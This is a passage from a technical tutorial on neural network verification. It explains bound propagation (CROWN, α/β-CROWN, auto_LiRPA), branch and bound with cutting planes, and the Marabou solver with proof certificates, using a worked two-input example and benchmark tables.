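The lines for a neuron depend on its l and u, so the tightness of the output range depends on these intermediate bounds. At z = 0 the upper line lies u|l|/(u + |l|) above the ReLU graph. If the verifier had established only that z1 and z2 lie in [-4, 4], the backward pass would give y ≤ x1 + 4, and therefore y ≤ 5, which is looser than the bound from plain intervals. Conversely, raising l from just −0.01 to 0 makes the neuron stable and removes its error. Loose intermediate bounds also increase computation later. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that they lead to deeper branching, and it proposes GPU algorithms that tighten the bounds of any layer without an external solver.

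The standard way to get tight intermediate bounds is to treat each hidden neuron as an output and run a backward pass from it. Other methods need less computation, and *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) compares how much each requires. One of them, forward mode, writes every neuron's bounds as linear functions of the input and carries them towards the output.

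| Method | Source of the hidden neurons' limits | Rough cost, in ordinary runs of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | intervals | 2 |
| Interval + backward | intervals | number of outputs |
| Forward | linear limits carried forward | number of inputs that can vary |
| Full backward | one backward pass per neuron | number of neurons bounded |

For a ten-class network on 32 × 32 colour images, these amounts of computation are about 2, 10, 3,072 and often tens of thousands. Full backward CROWN takes time proportional to m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons. This is still practical for networks of moderate size. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core.

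Xu and colleagues also work through a small network with two inputs and two hidden layers, which shows how much the extra computation tightens the bounds. The last row below gives the exact range, which one can find by going through the on/off patterns as in the worked network.

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | −56 | 32 |
| Forward | −56 | 24.3 |
| Backward, with hidden limits from forward mode | −42 | 24.3 |
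| Exact | −33 | 18.9 |

Bound propagation often runs out of memory before it runs out of time. In a backward pass, Λ has one row for each neuron being bounded and one column for each neuron in the layer the pass has reached. If a convolutional layer with 8,192 neurons is bounded in terms of an earlier one with 32,768, the full matrix holds 268 million coefficients, which take up one gibibyte in 32-bit floating point. The upper and lower bounds each need their own matrix. Wide convolutional layers in the middle of a network therefore use the most memory. The first hidden layer needs little because it is linear in the inputs, so intervals already give its exact range on a box. The output layer also needs little, since its matrix has few rows.

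Memory use during training follows the same pattern. For one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues report 4.4 GB of GPU memory for ordinary training, 7.1 GB with interval bounds, and 20.5 GB with intervals for the hidden layers and a backward pass from the ten outputs. A larger network, DenseNet, ran out of memory in the last setting.

The slopes also use memory, since each bounded neuron can have its own set of α values for all the layers before it. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), these slopes, rather than the network's weights, are the main memory bottleneck during branch and bound. Distributing the weights over several GPUs cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide fully connected networks and left the bounds bit-for-bit identical. Splitting the layers over two GPUs roughly halved peak memory but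 replaced some intermediate bounds with looser intervals.

A verifier can save computation by skipping the backward pass for any neuron that interval arithmetic already proves stable, because that neuron's output is exactly linear. It can also compute the most computationally intensive bounds once for the whole input region and reuse them in every subproblem, where they remain valid. On small networks, extra computation may be worthwhile. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) reports that α,β-CROWN used an exact integer-programming solver on CPUs for as many intermediate bounds as time allowed, and α-CROWN on GPUs for the rest.

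### auto_LiRPA

Early implementations of CROWN handled plain stacks of layers, and researchers had to derive the method again by hand for each new architecture. auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds inside α,β-CROWN, automates this derivation. It converts an ordinary PyTorch model into a graph in which each node is one operation. LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, the family of methods that includes CROWN.

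The algorithm resembles backpropagation, except that it passes coefficients of linear bounds between nodes instead of derivatives. Each type of operation has a rule that bounds its output by linear functions of its inputs. When a value feeds several later operations, the algorithm processes all of them and adds up their coefficients before moving on. Xu and colleagues prove that only the input nodes have nonzero coefficients at the end, and that the resulting linear bound is sound.

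Adding the coefficients can tighten bounds for networks with skip connections. In the earlier query for y − x1 ≥ 1.5, the path through the ReLU neurons contributes x1 + 2 and the skip connection contributes −x1. The x1 terms cancel, so the bound is y − x1 ≤ 2. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 5, and the true maximum is 1. The library's slope rule differs slightly from the original because it picks α = 0 when u equals |l|. On the worked network, this gives the exact lower bound of 0 before any optimisation.

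Other functions need their own lines:

- Sigmoid and tanh curve upwards below zero and downwards above it. Where the curve bends downwards, any tangent lies above it and the chord between the interval's endpoints lies below it, and where it bends upwards the two swap roles. If the interval contains zero, CROWN looks for a line through one endpoint that touches the curve on the other side of zero, and finds the point of contact by binary search.
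- For a product xy with x ≥ l_x and y ≥ l_y, the inequality (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 rearranges to xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y. The other three combinations of limits give one more lower bound and two upper bounds. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also valid, so the weight can be optimised just as α can.
- Softmax consists of exponentials, a sum and a division, and a verifier can relax these one after another. The separate relaxations need not preserve the fact that softmax outputs add up to 1, which makes attention layers hard to bound tightly.

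*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extends the graph with nodes that compute derivatives, so the same procedure can bound a network's gradient. Stability proofs for continuous-time controllers need such bounds.

A verifier can support an operation and still compute bounds too loose to be useful. Xu and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers against synonym substitutions. For a normally trained transformer with 82% accuracy, interval arithmetic verified only 0.6% of test sentences against a single substitution, while the forward and backward modes together verified 65%. For a normally trained LSTM, a recurrent network, the same combination verified none. How a network was trained can matter more than the bounding method. After the transformer was trained to make the bounds tight, either method verified about 77% of test sentences.

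### Zonotopes and star sets

Several other verifiers carry a geometric set forward through the network instead of passing coefficients backwards. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, among other sets. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Neurons can share coefficients, which records how they depend on each other. Linear layers transform a zonotope exactly. At an unstable ReLU, the standard construction uses parallel upper and lower lines and adds a new coefficient for the gap between them. On the worked network this gives x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2, so y lies in [-1, 3]. Star sets, which NNV and nnenum use, also allow linear constraints on the coefficients. They can represent the full triangle, or they can stay exact by splitting at each unstable ReLU, which reproduces the four cases of the worked network. However, finding a neuron's range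 from a constrained set normally requires solving two linear programs, which run poorly on GPUs. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) avoids them for constrained zonotopes by approximating the ranges with matrix operations alone.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Neither α-CROWN nor a linear program can lower the upper limit on y below 3. At x = (1, 0), both z1 and z2 equal 1, and each neuron's triangle allows an output of up to 1.5, although the real output is 1. The triangle is already the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU graph between l and u, so no better choice of lines exists.

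*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this limit applies to a large class of methods. Its framework covers CROWN, zonotope methods and several others that relax each activation function separately over its own range. The best bound in that framework comes from the tightest relaxation of each function, which for ReLU is the triangle. Some methods work with the dual problem, which bounds the answer by attaching a multiplier to each constraint. The paper proves that these methods have the same limit, even when they start from the original, unrelaxed network.

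α-CROWN's advantage over linear programming does not contradict this. It outperforms programs whose intermediate bounds came from a cheaper method. If a linear program computes every intermediate bound as well, each triangle is at least as tight as α-CROWN's, and so is the final bound.

Salman and colleagues ran that full calculation to test whether better optimisation would close the gap between proofs and attacks. They solved linear programs for every hidden neuron on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 CPU-years, and the gap mostly remained. On ten MNIST images of handwritten digits, the radius they could certify was typically 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius at which an attack succeeded, unless the network had been trained with a relaxation in mind. Weak attacks could explain part of this gap, so a comparison with an exact solver is more informative. On one small network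 trained against attacks, at radius 0.1, a fast greedy method failed to certify 71.3% of test images, the full linear program 61.6%, and an exact solver with an hour per image 34.4%. On a network trained to suit the relaxation, the figures were 17.2% for the full linear program and 14.5% for the exact solver. The barrier is therefore serious mainly for networks that were not built to be verified.

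Getting past it requires information that separate ranges leave out. In the worked network, the pair (z1, z2) always lies in a diamond inside the region that the separate ranges allow. One remedy is to relax a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU together, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does. On the square, ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. Similarly, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum and proves the property. In larger networks, the number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so an algorithm has to find the useful ones.

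Semidefinite programming, which is more general than linear programming but much slower, can also capture interactions between neurons. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) instead presents a method designed to retain more of the shape of the reachable set within a GPU backward pass, using extra multipliers that gradient steps can tune. α,β-CROWN can add further linear constraints, called cuts, for the same purpose. However, it gets past the barrier mainly by splitting unstable neurons into their on and off cases, which removes the triangle.

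## How branch and bound settles the undecided cases

Bound propagation leaves the worked query undecided, because it proves only that y is at most 3, while the limit is 2.5. Branch and bound divides such a query into subproblems until the same kind of bound can settle each one. This is valid because the original query is sat exactly when at least one subproblem is sat. However, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that the search tree can grow exponentially.

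### The loop

Wang and colleagues describe the version of branch and bound that α,β-CROWN uses. The property must have the form "f(x) is positive for every allowed x", so for the network in the worked example, f = 2.5 − y.

1. The verifier computes a lower bound on f over the whole region. If the bound is positive, the answer is unsat.
2. Otherwise it takes a batch of n undecided subproblems and chooses one unstable neuron to split in each.
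3. Each subproblem becomes two children, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The GPU bounds all 2n children together.
4. The verifier discards every child with a positive lower bound and keeps the rest.
5. It also runs the network on the input that minimises each child's linear bound. If f is not positive there, that input is a counterexample and the answer is sat.
6. It returns to step 2 until no subproblem is left, in which case the answer is unsat, or until it runs out of time or memory.

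Running the network on those inputs takes little computation and sometimes ends the search early. The first bound, x1 + 2, is largest at x1 = 1, where the network outputs 2. If the limit on y were 1.5, the verifier would have a counterexample before splitting anything.

Most intermediate bounds stay fixed after step 1. Wang and colleagues found that recomputing them for every child subproblem took too long, so they update only the bounds of the neuron that was just split. This makes each bound looser but lets the verifier get through many more subproblems, which worked better for most of their models.

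For the worked network, splitting z1 and then z2 gives this tree:

```
whole square       y ≤ 3    undecided
├─ z1 ≤ 0          y ≤ 2    settled
└─ z1 ≥ 0          y ≤ 3    undecided
   ├─ z2 ≤ 0       y ≤ 2    settled
   └─ z2 ≥ 0       y ≤ 2    settled
```

With z1 off, the first ReLU outputs zero, so y ≤ z2/2 + 1, which is at most 2. With z1 on, the first ReLU outputs z1, so y ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. This upper bound still reaches 3 at (1, 1). After the second split, the network is linear in each branch and y is at most 2 in both, as in the table of four cases.

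The verifier therefore needs three leaves to prove that y stays below 2.5. Checking every on/off pattern would take four, but the verifier doesn't have to split z2 when z1 is off. Skipping one case matters little here, but with hundreds of unstable neurons, the method is only practical if the verifier can close most branches after splitting a small fraction of the neurons.

### β-CROWN

A split restricts the inputs that matter. For example, the branch z1 ≥ 0 contains only half of the square. CROWN uses the split to replace a neuron's relaxation lines with an exact line, but it still optimises over the whole input box. When both neurons are on, y = 2·x1, and CROWN computes a lower bound of −2 by minimising over the whole square, at x1 = −1. But no input with x1 = −1 has both neurons on, and the true minimum in the branch is 0.

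β-CROWN brings the missing constraints in as Lagrange multipliers. Take any β1 and β2 that are at least zero. Inside the branch, β1·z1 and β2·z2 cannot be negative, so subtracting them from y can only lower it:

y ≥ z1 + z2 − β1·z1 − β2·z2 = (2 − β1 − β2)·x1 + (β2 − β1)·x2.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the square is −|2 − β1 − β2| − |β2 − β1|. Setting both multipliers to 0 gives CROWN's bound of −2, setting both to 0.5 gives −1, and setting both to 1 gives 0, which is exact. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound. The verifier tunes the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient steps.

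The backward recursion changes only slightly. When computing an upper bound, the verifier adds β to the entry of M for each neuron that a split fixes as active, and subtracts it for each neuron that a split fixes as inactive. For a lower bound, the signs swap.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed intermediate bounds, the best α and β give the same result as a linear program that includes every split constraint. This result also closed a gap in completeness. Xu and colleagues had pointed out that branch and bound with a sound bounding method can remain undecided even after splitting every unstable neuron, because bounds that ignore the split constraints cannot reveal when a branch's splits contradict each other. Their verifier therefore needed a linear-programming solver to check for such branches.

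β-CROWN can detect a branch whose split constraints contradict each other. Suppose the worked query allowed only x1 between −1 and −0.5. Both neurons would be unstable, but they could never both be on, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is negative. In the branch that assumes both are on, setting β1 = β2 = β above 1 gives a lower bound on y of β − 1. This bound grows without limit as β grows, which shows that the branch is empty. The optimiser may stop too early to detect this, and the verifier then does some unnecessary splitting but remains sound.

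The table shows average results from 2021 for 100 properties of a small CIFAR-10 network called Base, with a one-hour time limit. BaBSR and filtered smart branching (FSB) are two ways of choosing the neuron to split.

| Bounding method and branching rule | Time (s) | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, BaBSR | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN on a GPU without split constraints (Xu and colleagues) | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
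| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

β-CROWN with FSB searches much larger trees than the linear-programming verifier, so its advantage comes from processing branches faster. It processed roughly 1,800 branches a second, while the linear-programming verifier processed about one every two seconds. The older figures are as originally published, so hardware may explain some of the difference.

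Splitting also did better than a tighter relaxation. On an MNIST network trained against attacks, a semidefinite method certified 43.4% of test images, its developers reported, and took over 20 hours for each. On the 200 test images that Wang and colleagues used, β-CROWN certified 70.5% and took an average of 21 seconds per image. Attacks showed that no sound verifier could exceed 76.5% on those images. The convex relaxation barrier still applies to every subproblem, but the remaining error becomes small with enough subproblems.

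### Choosing the neuron to split

A bad split can leave both children as hard as their parent, and bounding the children of every candidate would take too long. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) introduced BaBSR, which scores each unstable neuron with a quick estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound, then splits the neuron with the highest score. The two neurons in the worked network are symmetric, so their scores tie.

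Filtered smart branching (FSB), from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), uses those scores only to select a few candidates. It then bounds both children of each candidate and keeps the split that actually improves the bounds most. In the table above, switching from BaBSR to FSB cut the number of branches by 59% and roughly halved the time. The speedup was smaller on Deep, an easier network in the same benchmark, where branches fell from 205 to 41 but the time fell only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds.

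*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports that FSB is still the best branching heuristic available in α,β-CROWN. The paper treats FSB as a special case of looking ahead, in which the verifier simulates one level of the tree before choosing a split.

### Splitting the inputs

A verifier can also cut the input box itself. Halving the range of x1 in the worked network gives a bound of 4/3 for x1 in [-1, 0], which settles that half, and 8/3 for [0, 1], which is still too high. Halving the second range again settles the query with three leaves:

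| x1 | Range of z1 and z2 | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| [-1, 0] | [-2, 1] | 4/3 |
| [0, 0.5] | [-1, 1.5] | 1.8 |
| [0.5, 1] | [-0.5, 2] | 2.4 |

Splitting x2 first is worse because both halves then have a bound of 8/3 and need another split, so the proof needs at least four leaves. Halving x2 again in each half is enough, with bounds of 2.3 and 2.4. *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes two rules for choosing which input to split. ReluVal, an early verifier, uses gradients to find the inputs that most affect the output, while BaBSB estimates how much splitting each input would improve the bound.

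Input splitting narrows the range of every neuron, whereas a ReLU split fixes a single neuron as active or inactive. Input splitting works best when the network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once produces 32 boxes, but halving each of the 3,072 values of a small colour image produces so many that the count has 925 digits. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that ACAS Xu and the database benchmark NN4Sys require input splitting, and it uses ReLU splitting for image classifiers.

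Input splitting also needs a gap between the true maximum and the limit. Suppose the property were y ≤ 2, where the limit equals the true maximum. The ReLU tree above proves it with the same three leaves, but input splitting never finishes. Because z2 is zero at the corner (1, 1), it remains unstable in any box that contains that corner, and the relaxation's upper bound on y stays above 2 however small the box is.

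### Cutting planes

Besides splitting, a verifier can remove relaxation error by adding constraints. A mixed-integer program gives each unstable ReLU a variable p, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Letting p take any value between 0 and 1 produces the triangle relaxation. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that excludes some of these fractional solutions but no real behaviour of the network. In the worked example, ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ 2 is a valid cut and proves the property with no splits. However, this cut already contains the answer, and a verifier has to find useful cuts without knowing it.

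GCP-CROWN, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, lets bound propagation use any linear constraint on neurons in any layers. Each of these constraints, called cuts, gets its own multiplier, much as each split does in β-CROWN. The cuts come from a commercial mixed-integer solver, which runs on the CPU with its own branching turned off. Meanwhile, the GPU runs branch and bound and adds new cuts as they arrive.

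On the Base network, this reduced the average number of branches from 208,018 to 2,581 and the average time from 118 seconds to 4. GCP-CROWN solved all 300 properties in that benchmark. On oval21, a harder benchmark, it verified 22 or 23 (the paper gives both numbers) of the 27 instances that attacks had not broken. The best tools in the 2021 competition had verified 11.

The mixed-integer solver limits how far this can scale. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, report that on networks with roughly 5 to 30 million parameters, the solver could not finish even its first linear program within 200 seconds. Their method, BICCOS, derives cuts from subproblems in which the verifier has already ruled out a counterexample. If it has ruled out the subproblem with neurons 1 and 3 both off, any counterexample must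 have at least one of them on, which gives the cut p1 + p3 ≥ 1.

In the worked network, settling the branch z1 ≤ 0 gives the cut p1 = 1. This cut is useless in the same tree because z1 is already on in the only remaining branch. It would help in a tree that had split z2 first, where it would immediately lower the bound on the branch z2 ≥ 0 from 3 to 2. BICCOS therefore grows several shallow trees before the main search and shares cuts among them.

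It also tries to shorten each cut by dropping the splits that improved the bound least and checking whether the subproblem is still settled without them. Suppose a leaf has z2 on and z1 off. Its cut is p2 ≤ p1, but if z1 being off is enough to settle the leaf, the stronger cut p1 = 1 also holds.

BICCOS increased the number of verified instances from 119 to 125 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on a TinyImageNet benchmark. On one CIFAR-10 network, CNN-B-Adv, it raised the share of verified images from 47.5% to 54.5%, compared with 49% for GCP-CROWN. Its effect on tree size was less consistent, with the average number of subproblems falling from 63,810 to 9,903 for one network but rising from 1,566 to 10,060 for another. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cuts may help less on some models. The increase may also be because the averages cover only verified instances, and a stronger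 method verifies harder ones. Growing the extra trees takes 2 to 10 seconds, and shortening the cuts adds 3 to 20 seconds on hard instances, so BICCOS can be slower on easy queries.

Cuts also change the best order in which to explore the tree. In β-CROWN, the order makes little difference when the property holds, because branches share no information and the verifier has to settle all of them. GCP-CROWN explores the easiest subproblems first so that the solver has time to produce cuts for the hard ones. BICCOS explores the tree level by level because subproblems with few splits give stronger cuts. When the property is false, a single counterexample ends the search, so the order can matter even without cuts. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) aims to improve on the basic first-in, first-out queue.

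α,β-CROWN's entry in the 2026 competition still used both kinds of cuts, according to Ladner and colleagues. For smaller networks, it could also pass the entire query to a mixed-integer solver, along with tight intermediate bounds from α-CROWN.

### Nonlinearities other than ReLU

A ReLU can be split at zero into two linear pieces, but a sine or a product has no such point, so splitting reduces the relaxation error without removing it. For example, x² on an interval of width w can be bounded above by its chord and below by its tangent at the midpoint, and the area between these two lines is w³/4. Splitting the interval in half reduces the total area to a quarter of that, but no finite number of splits brings it to zero, which makes completeness hard to guarantee.

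*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB to handle such functions. The midpoint is the best place to split for x², but not for many other functions. For each interval in a grid of possible intervals, GenBaB calculates in advance the split point that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines. It stores these points in a table, which takes between 49 seconds and 13 minutes to compute for each model and can be reused for every query on that model.

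GenBaB also has its own rule for choosing neurons. BaBSR saves time by stopping its calculation close to the neuron and ignoring the remaining linear terms. GenBaB replaces those terms with linear bounds it saved during the first pass, so its estimate takes the input region into account.

| CIFAR-10 network | No splitting | Basic splitting | New selection rule | Rule and optimised points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
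| Sine, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 500 neurons | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

The figures are the number of instances verified out of 100, after Shi and colleagues removed those that plain CROWN could prove or an attack could break. For the sine network, nearly all the improvement comes from the selection rule. On the larger GeLU network (GeLU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU), the full method does no better than basic splitting.

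On vision transformers, almost all of the improvement came from splitting ReLU neurons. GenBaB raised the number of verified instances on four small models from 1, 3, 11 and 7 to 49, 72, 65 and 56, but splitting only the ReLUs already verified 47, 70, 63 and 55. Splitting other operations, such as products and exponentials, added only one or two instances per model. These splits helped somewhat more on ml4acopf, the electricity-grid benchmark. One of its 23 instances has a counterexample, and GenBaB verified the other 22. It verified 16 without any splitting, and 18 or 21 with ReLU splits alone, depending on the selection rule.

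### Clip-and-Verify

Each bound and each split limits where a counterexample could be, but the basic loop keeps its intermediate bounds fixed instead of using these limits to update them. *Clip-and-Verify* turns the limits into linear constraints on the inputs and uses them to tighten later bounds.

In the worked network, this reduces the number of leaves needed to prove the property from three to two. The first bound was y ≤ x1 + 2, so y can reach 2.5 only if x1 is at least 0.5. When the verifier splits x1 at zero, the half [-1, 0] contains no such input and is settled at once. The other half shrinks from [0, 1] to [0.5, 1], where the bound is 2.4, so it is settled too.

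This version, relaxed clipping, replaces a box with the smallest box that contains every input still in question. It takes very little computation, but some constraints don't shrink the box. For example, x1 + x2 ≥ 0 rules out half the square, yet the smallest box around the remaining triangle is still the whole square. Complete clipping uses the constraint to tighten a neuron's bounds directly. For a neuron whose input is 2·x1 + x2, it raises the lower bound from −3 to −1, because the sum equals x1 + (x1 + x2), where x1 is at least −1 and x1 + x2 is at least 0.

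With one constraint, complete clipping optimises a single multiplier exactly by sorting the points at which the slope changes. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU and gave bounds about as accurate as those from a commercial linear-programming solver limited to ten iterations, which took 2.47 seconds.

On benchmarks that use input splitting, complete clipping greatly reduced the number of subproblems but did not always save time:

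| Benchmark | Reduction in subproblems | Time without clipping (s) | Relaxed clipping (s) | Complete clipping (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (neural controllers) | 96% | 115 | 99 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 79% | 281 | 151 | 169 |
| NN4Sys | 52% | 1,581 | 1,194 | 2,846 |

The reductions are for complete clipping. The number of verified instances rose by one on ACAS Xu and stayed the same on the other two. On NN4Sys, the extra work for each subproblem outweighed the work saved by the smaller tree. Clipping made the greatest difference on stability proofs for a simulated quadrotor. Without it, α,β-CROWN reached the three-day limit on both versions of the task. With complete clipping, it finished them in about 22 and 29 hours, and with relaxed clipping it finished only the easier one.

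For ReLU splitting, *Clip-and-Verify* compares several methods on the same hardware. The last column gives the number of instances that attacks failed to break, which is the most a sound verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
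| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

BICCOS scores slightly lower here than the 125 and 140 in its own paper, so differences of a few instances between papers don't mean much. On oval22, the smallest of these benchmarks, cuts and clipping together leave only two instances undecided. On CIFAR-100, 37 instances remain undecided after the attacks and all of these verifiers.

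## How Marabou works and how its answers can be checked

Like α,β-CROWN, Marabou splits undecided neurons into on and off cases. For each case, α,β-CROWN computes a bound on the output, whereas Marabou looks for numbers that satisfy a list of constraints. Marabou's method is slower on large networks, but users can write their own constraints on any part of the network. For some unsat answers, Marabou can also produce a proof certificate, which is data that a separate program can use to check the answer.

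### A query as a list of constraints

Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe the tool's current design. Marabou gives every quantity in the network its own variable. If a1 and a2 are the outputs of the two ReLU neurons, the worked query becomes:

| Kind of constraint | Worked query |
|---|---|
| Bounds | −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, y ≥ 2.5 |
| Linear equations | z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, y = a1 + a2 |
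| Piecewise-linear constraints | a1 = ReLU(z1), a2 = ReLU(z2) |

A piecewise linear constraint can be split into a few cases, each of which is linear. A ReLU, for example, has two cases, "on" and "off". Without the piecewise linear constraints, the bounds and equations form a linear program, which Marabou can solve with its own simplex engine or with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

#### Tightening the bounds

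A preprocessor first propagates bounds repeatedly through all the constraints, including the output condition. This should be enough to settle the worked query without splitting. Since y is at least 2.5 and a2 is at most 2, a1 must be at least 0.5, so the first neuron is on. By the same argument, the second neuron is also on. Then y = 2·x1, which cannot exceed 2, so the query is unsat. Plain CROWN does not reach this result because it computes an upper bound on y without using the assumption that y is at least 2.5.

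On larger networks, the preprocessor usually leaves many neurons undecided, so Marabou tightens bounds again each time the search reaches a new case. By default, it does this with a CROWN-style pass through the layers. Marabou works out the layer structure from the constraints, so the pass also helps with queries that users write by hand.

#### Searching for a solution

The later steps are easiest to see on the worked query if we skip the preprocessor's shortcut. The linear program then still allows y = 3 at (1, 0), because the triangle relaxation lets a1 and a2 each be 1.5 instead of 1.

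Marabou then tries to repair such solutions with DeepSoI, a procedure named after the "sum of infeasibilities" that it minimises. For a ReLU, the infeasibility is the gap between a and ReLU(z). The sum of these gaps is not convex, so DeepSoI guesses which neurons are on to make it linear. It then minimises the sum with the linear-programming solver and changes some of the guesses at random. A sum of zero means the solution is a real counterexample.

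If both neurons in the worked network are on, the sum is (a1 − z1) + (a2 − z2) = y − 2·x1. This is at least 0.5, since y ≥ 2.5 and x1 ≤ 1, and no other guess gives a sum below 0.5. If the constraint were y ≥ 1.5, the sum would reach zero at (1, 0), where y = 2, and Marabou would return sat without splitting.

#### Splitting only when necessary

If this search finds no solution, Marabou eventually has to split a neuron. It chooses the one with the largest estimated effect on the sum. Splitting z1 first in the worked network gives the same three-leaf tree as branch and bound.

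Marabou 2.0 also made each split faster. The preprocessor adds a variable s = a − z for each ReLU, so that "on" means s = 0 and "off" means a = 0. A split then only changes bounds, so the simplex engine doesn't have to rebuild its table of equations. Wu and colleagues estimate that this more than halved the engine's running time.

Marabou can use several processor cores in two ways. In split-and-conquer mode, it divides the query into independent parts, hands them to idle workers and divides them again as needed. By default, it splits the input ranges if the network has at most ten inputs and splits neurons otherwise. In portfolio mode, every worker attempts the whole query with a different random seed.

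Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries, using one core and a one-hour limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

### Running Marabou

Marabou runs on Linux and macOS, and users can install it with pip. The command-line program takes an ONNX network and a VNN-LIB property, or files in Marabou's own formats. The Python interface is more flexible. This script checks the worked query:

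```python
from maraboupy import Marabou

net = Marabou.read_onnx("worked.onnx")
x = net.inputVars[0].flatten()
y = net.outputVars[0].flatten()

for v in x:
    net.setLowerBound(v, -1.0)
    net.setUpperBound(v, 1.0)
net.setLowerBound(y[0], 2.5)

options = Marabou.createOptions(snc=True, numWorkers=4)
result, values, stats = net.solve(options=options)
```

The option `snc` turns on split-and-conquer. Setting `solveWithMILP` instead makes Marabou tighten the bounds and then pass the whole query to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program. This is worth trying because the two solvers tend to do well on different queries. Setting `produceProofs` turns on certificates, but as of 2024 this did not work with parallel solving.

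Through Python, a user can add constraints on any variables, including hidden neurons and variables from different networks. Wu and colleagues describe two uses that would be awkward to write as an ordinary robustness query. In one, they hand-encoded Decima, a graph neural network that schedules jobs on computing clusters, and checked whether cluster users could get their jobs scheduled earlier by misreporting the resources they need. Marabou proved that they could not for most of the job profiles examined, but for some it found cases where misreporting worked.

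The other use was a search for infinite loops in a robot's navigation. The query contained k copies of the robot's controller, with constraints that linked each step to the next and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops in cases where gradient-based searches had found none, and researchers also observed such loops in the real world.

The specification language Vehicle can also generate Marabou queries, and in version 0.5 Marabou is the only verifier that it can call.

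### How a certificate refutes a case

When Marabou returns unsat, it has built a tree of splits in which every leaf is contradictory. Each leaf contains only linear constraints. By Farkas' lemma, if linear constraints have no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction.

Take the leaf where z1 is off, so a1 = 0 and y = a2. Three constraints are enough:

| Constraint | Weight |
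|---|---|
| a2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 1 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 1/2 |
| −x2 ≤ 1 | 1/2 |

Adding them with these weights cancels x1 and x2 and leaves a2 ≤ 2. So y is at most 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. Checking the weights takes only multiplication and addition, even if finding them requires a sophisticated solver.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues built this idea into Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Their certificates store one weight for each linear equation. The checker adds up the weighted equations to get a single expression that must equal zero, then uses the bounds to calculate its largest possible value. If that value is negative, the leaf has no solution.

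The worked query has these equations, of which the last two apply only when the neuron in question is on:

- E1: x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
- E2: x1 − x2 − z2 = 0
- E3: a1 + a2 − y = 0
- E4: z1 − a1 = 0
- E5: z2 − a2 = 0

With the initial bounds a1 ≤ 2 and a2 ≤ 2, the whole certificate fits in a small table:

| Leaf | Equations with weight 1 | Sum | Largest value of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 off | E3 | a1 + a2 − y | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
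| z1 on, z2 off | E3 | a1 + a2 − y | 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| both on | all five | 2·x1 − y | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The checker also confirms that each split covers both cases of a ReLU in the query. Otherwise a certificate could leave out a difficult branch.

#### Bounds that change during the search

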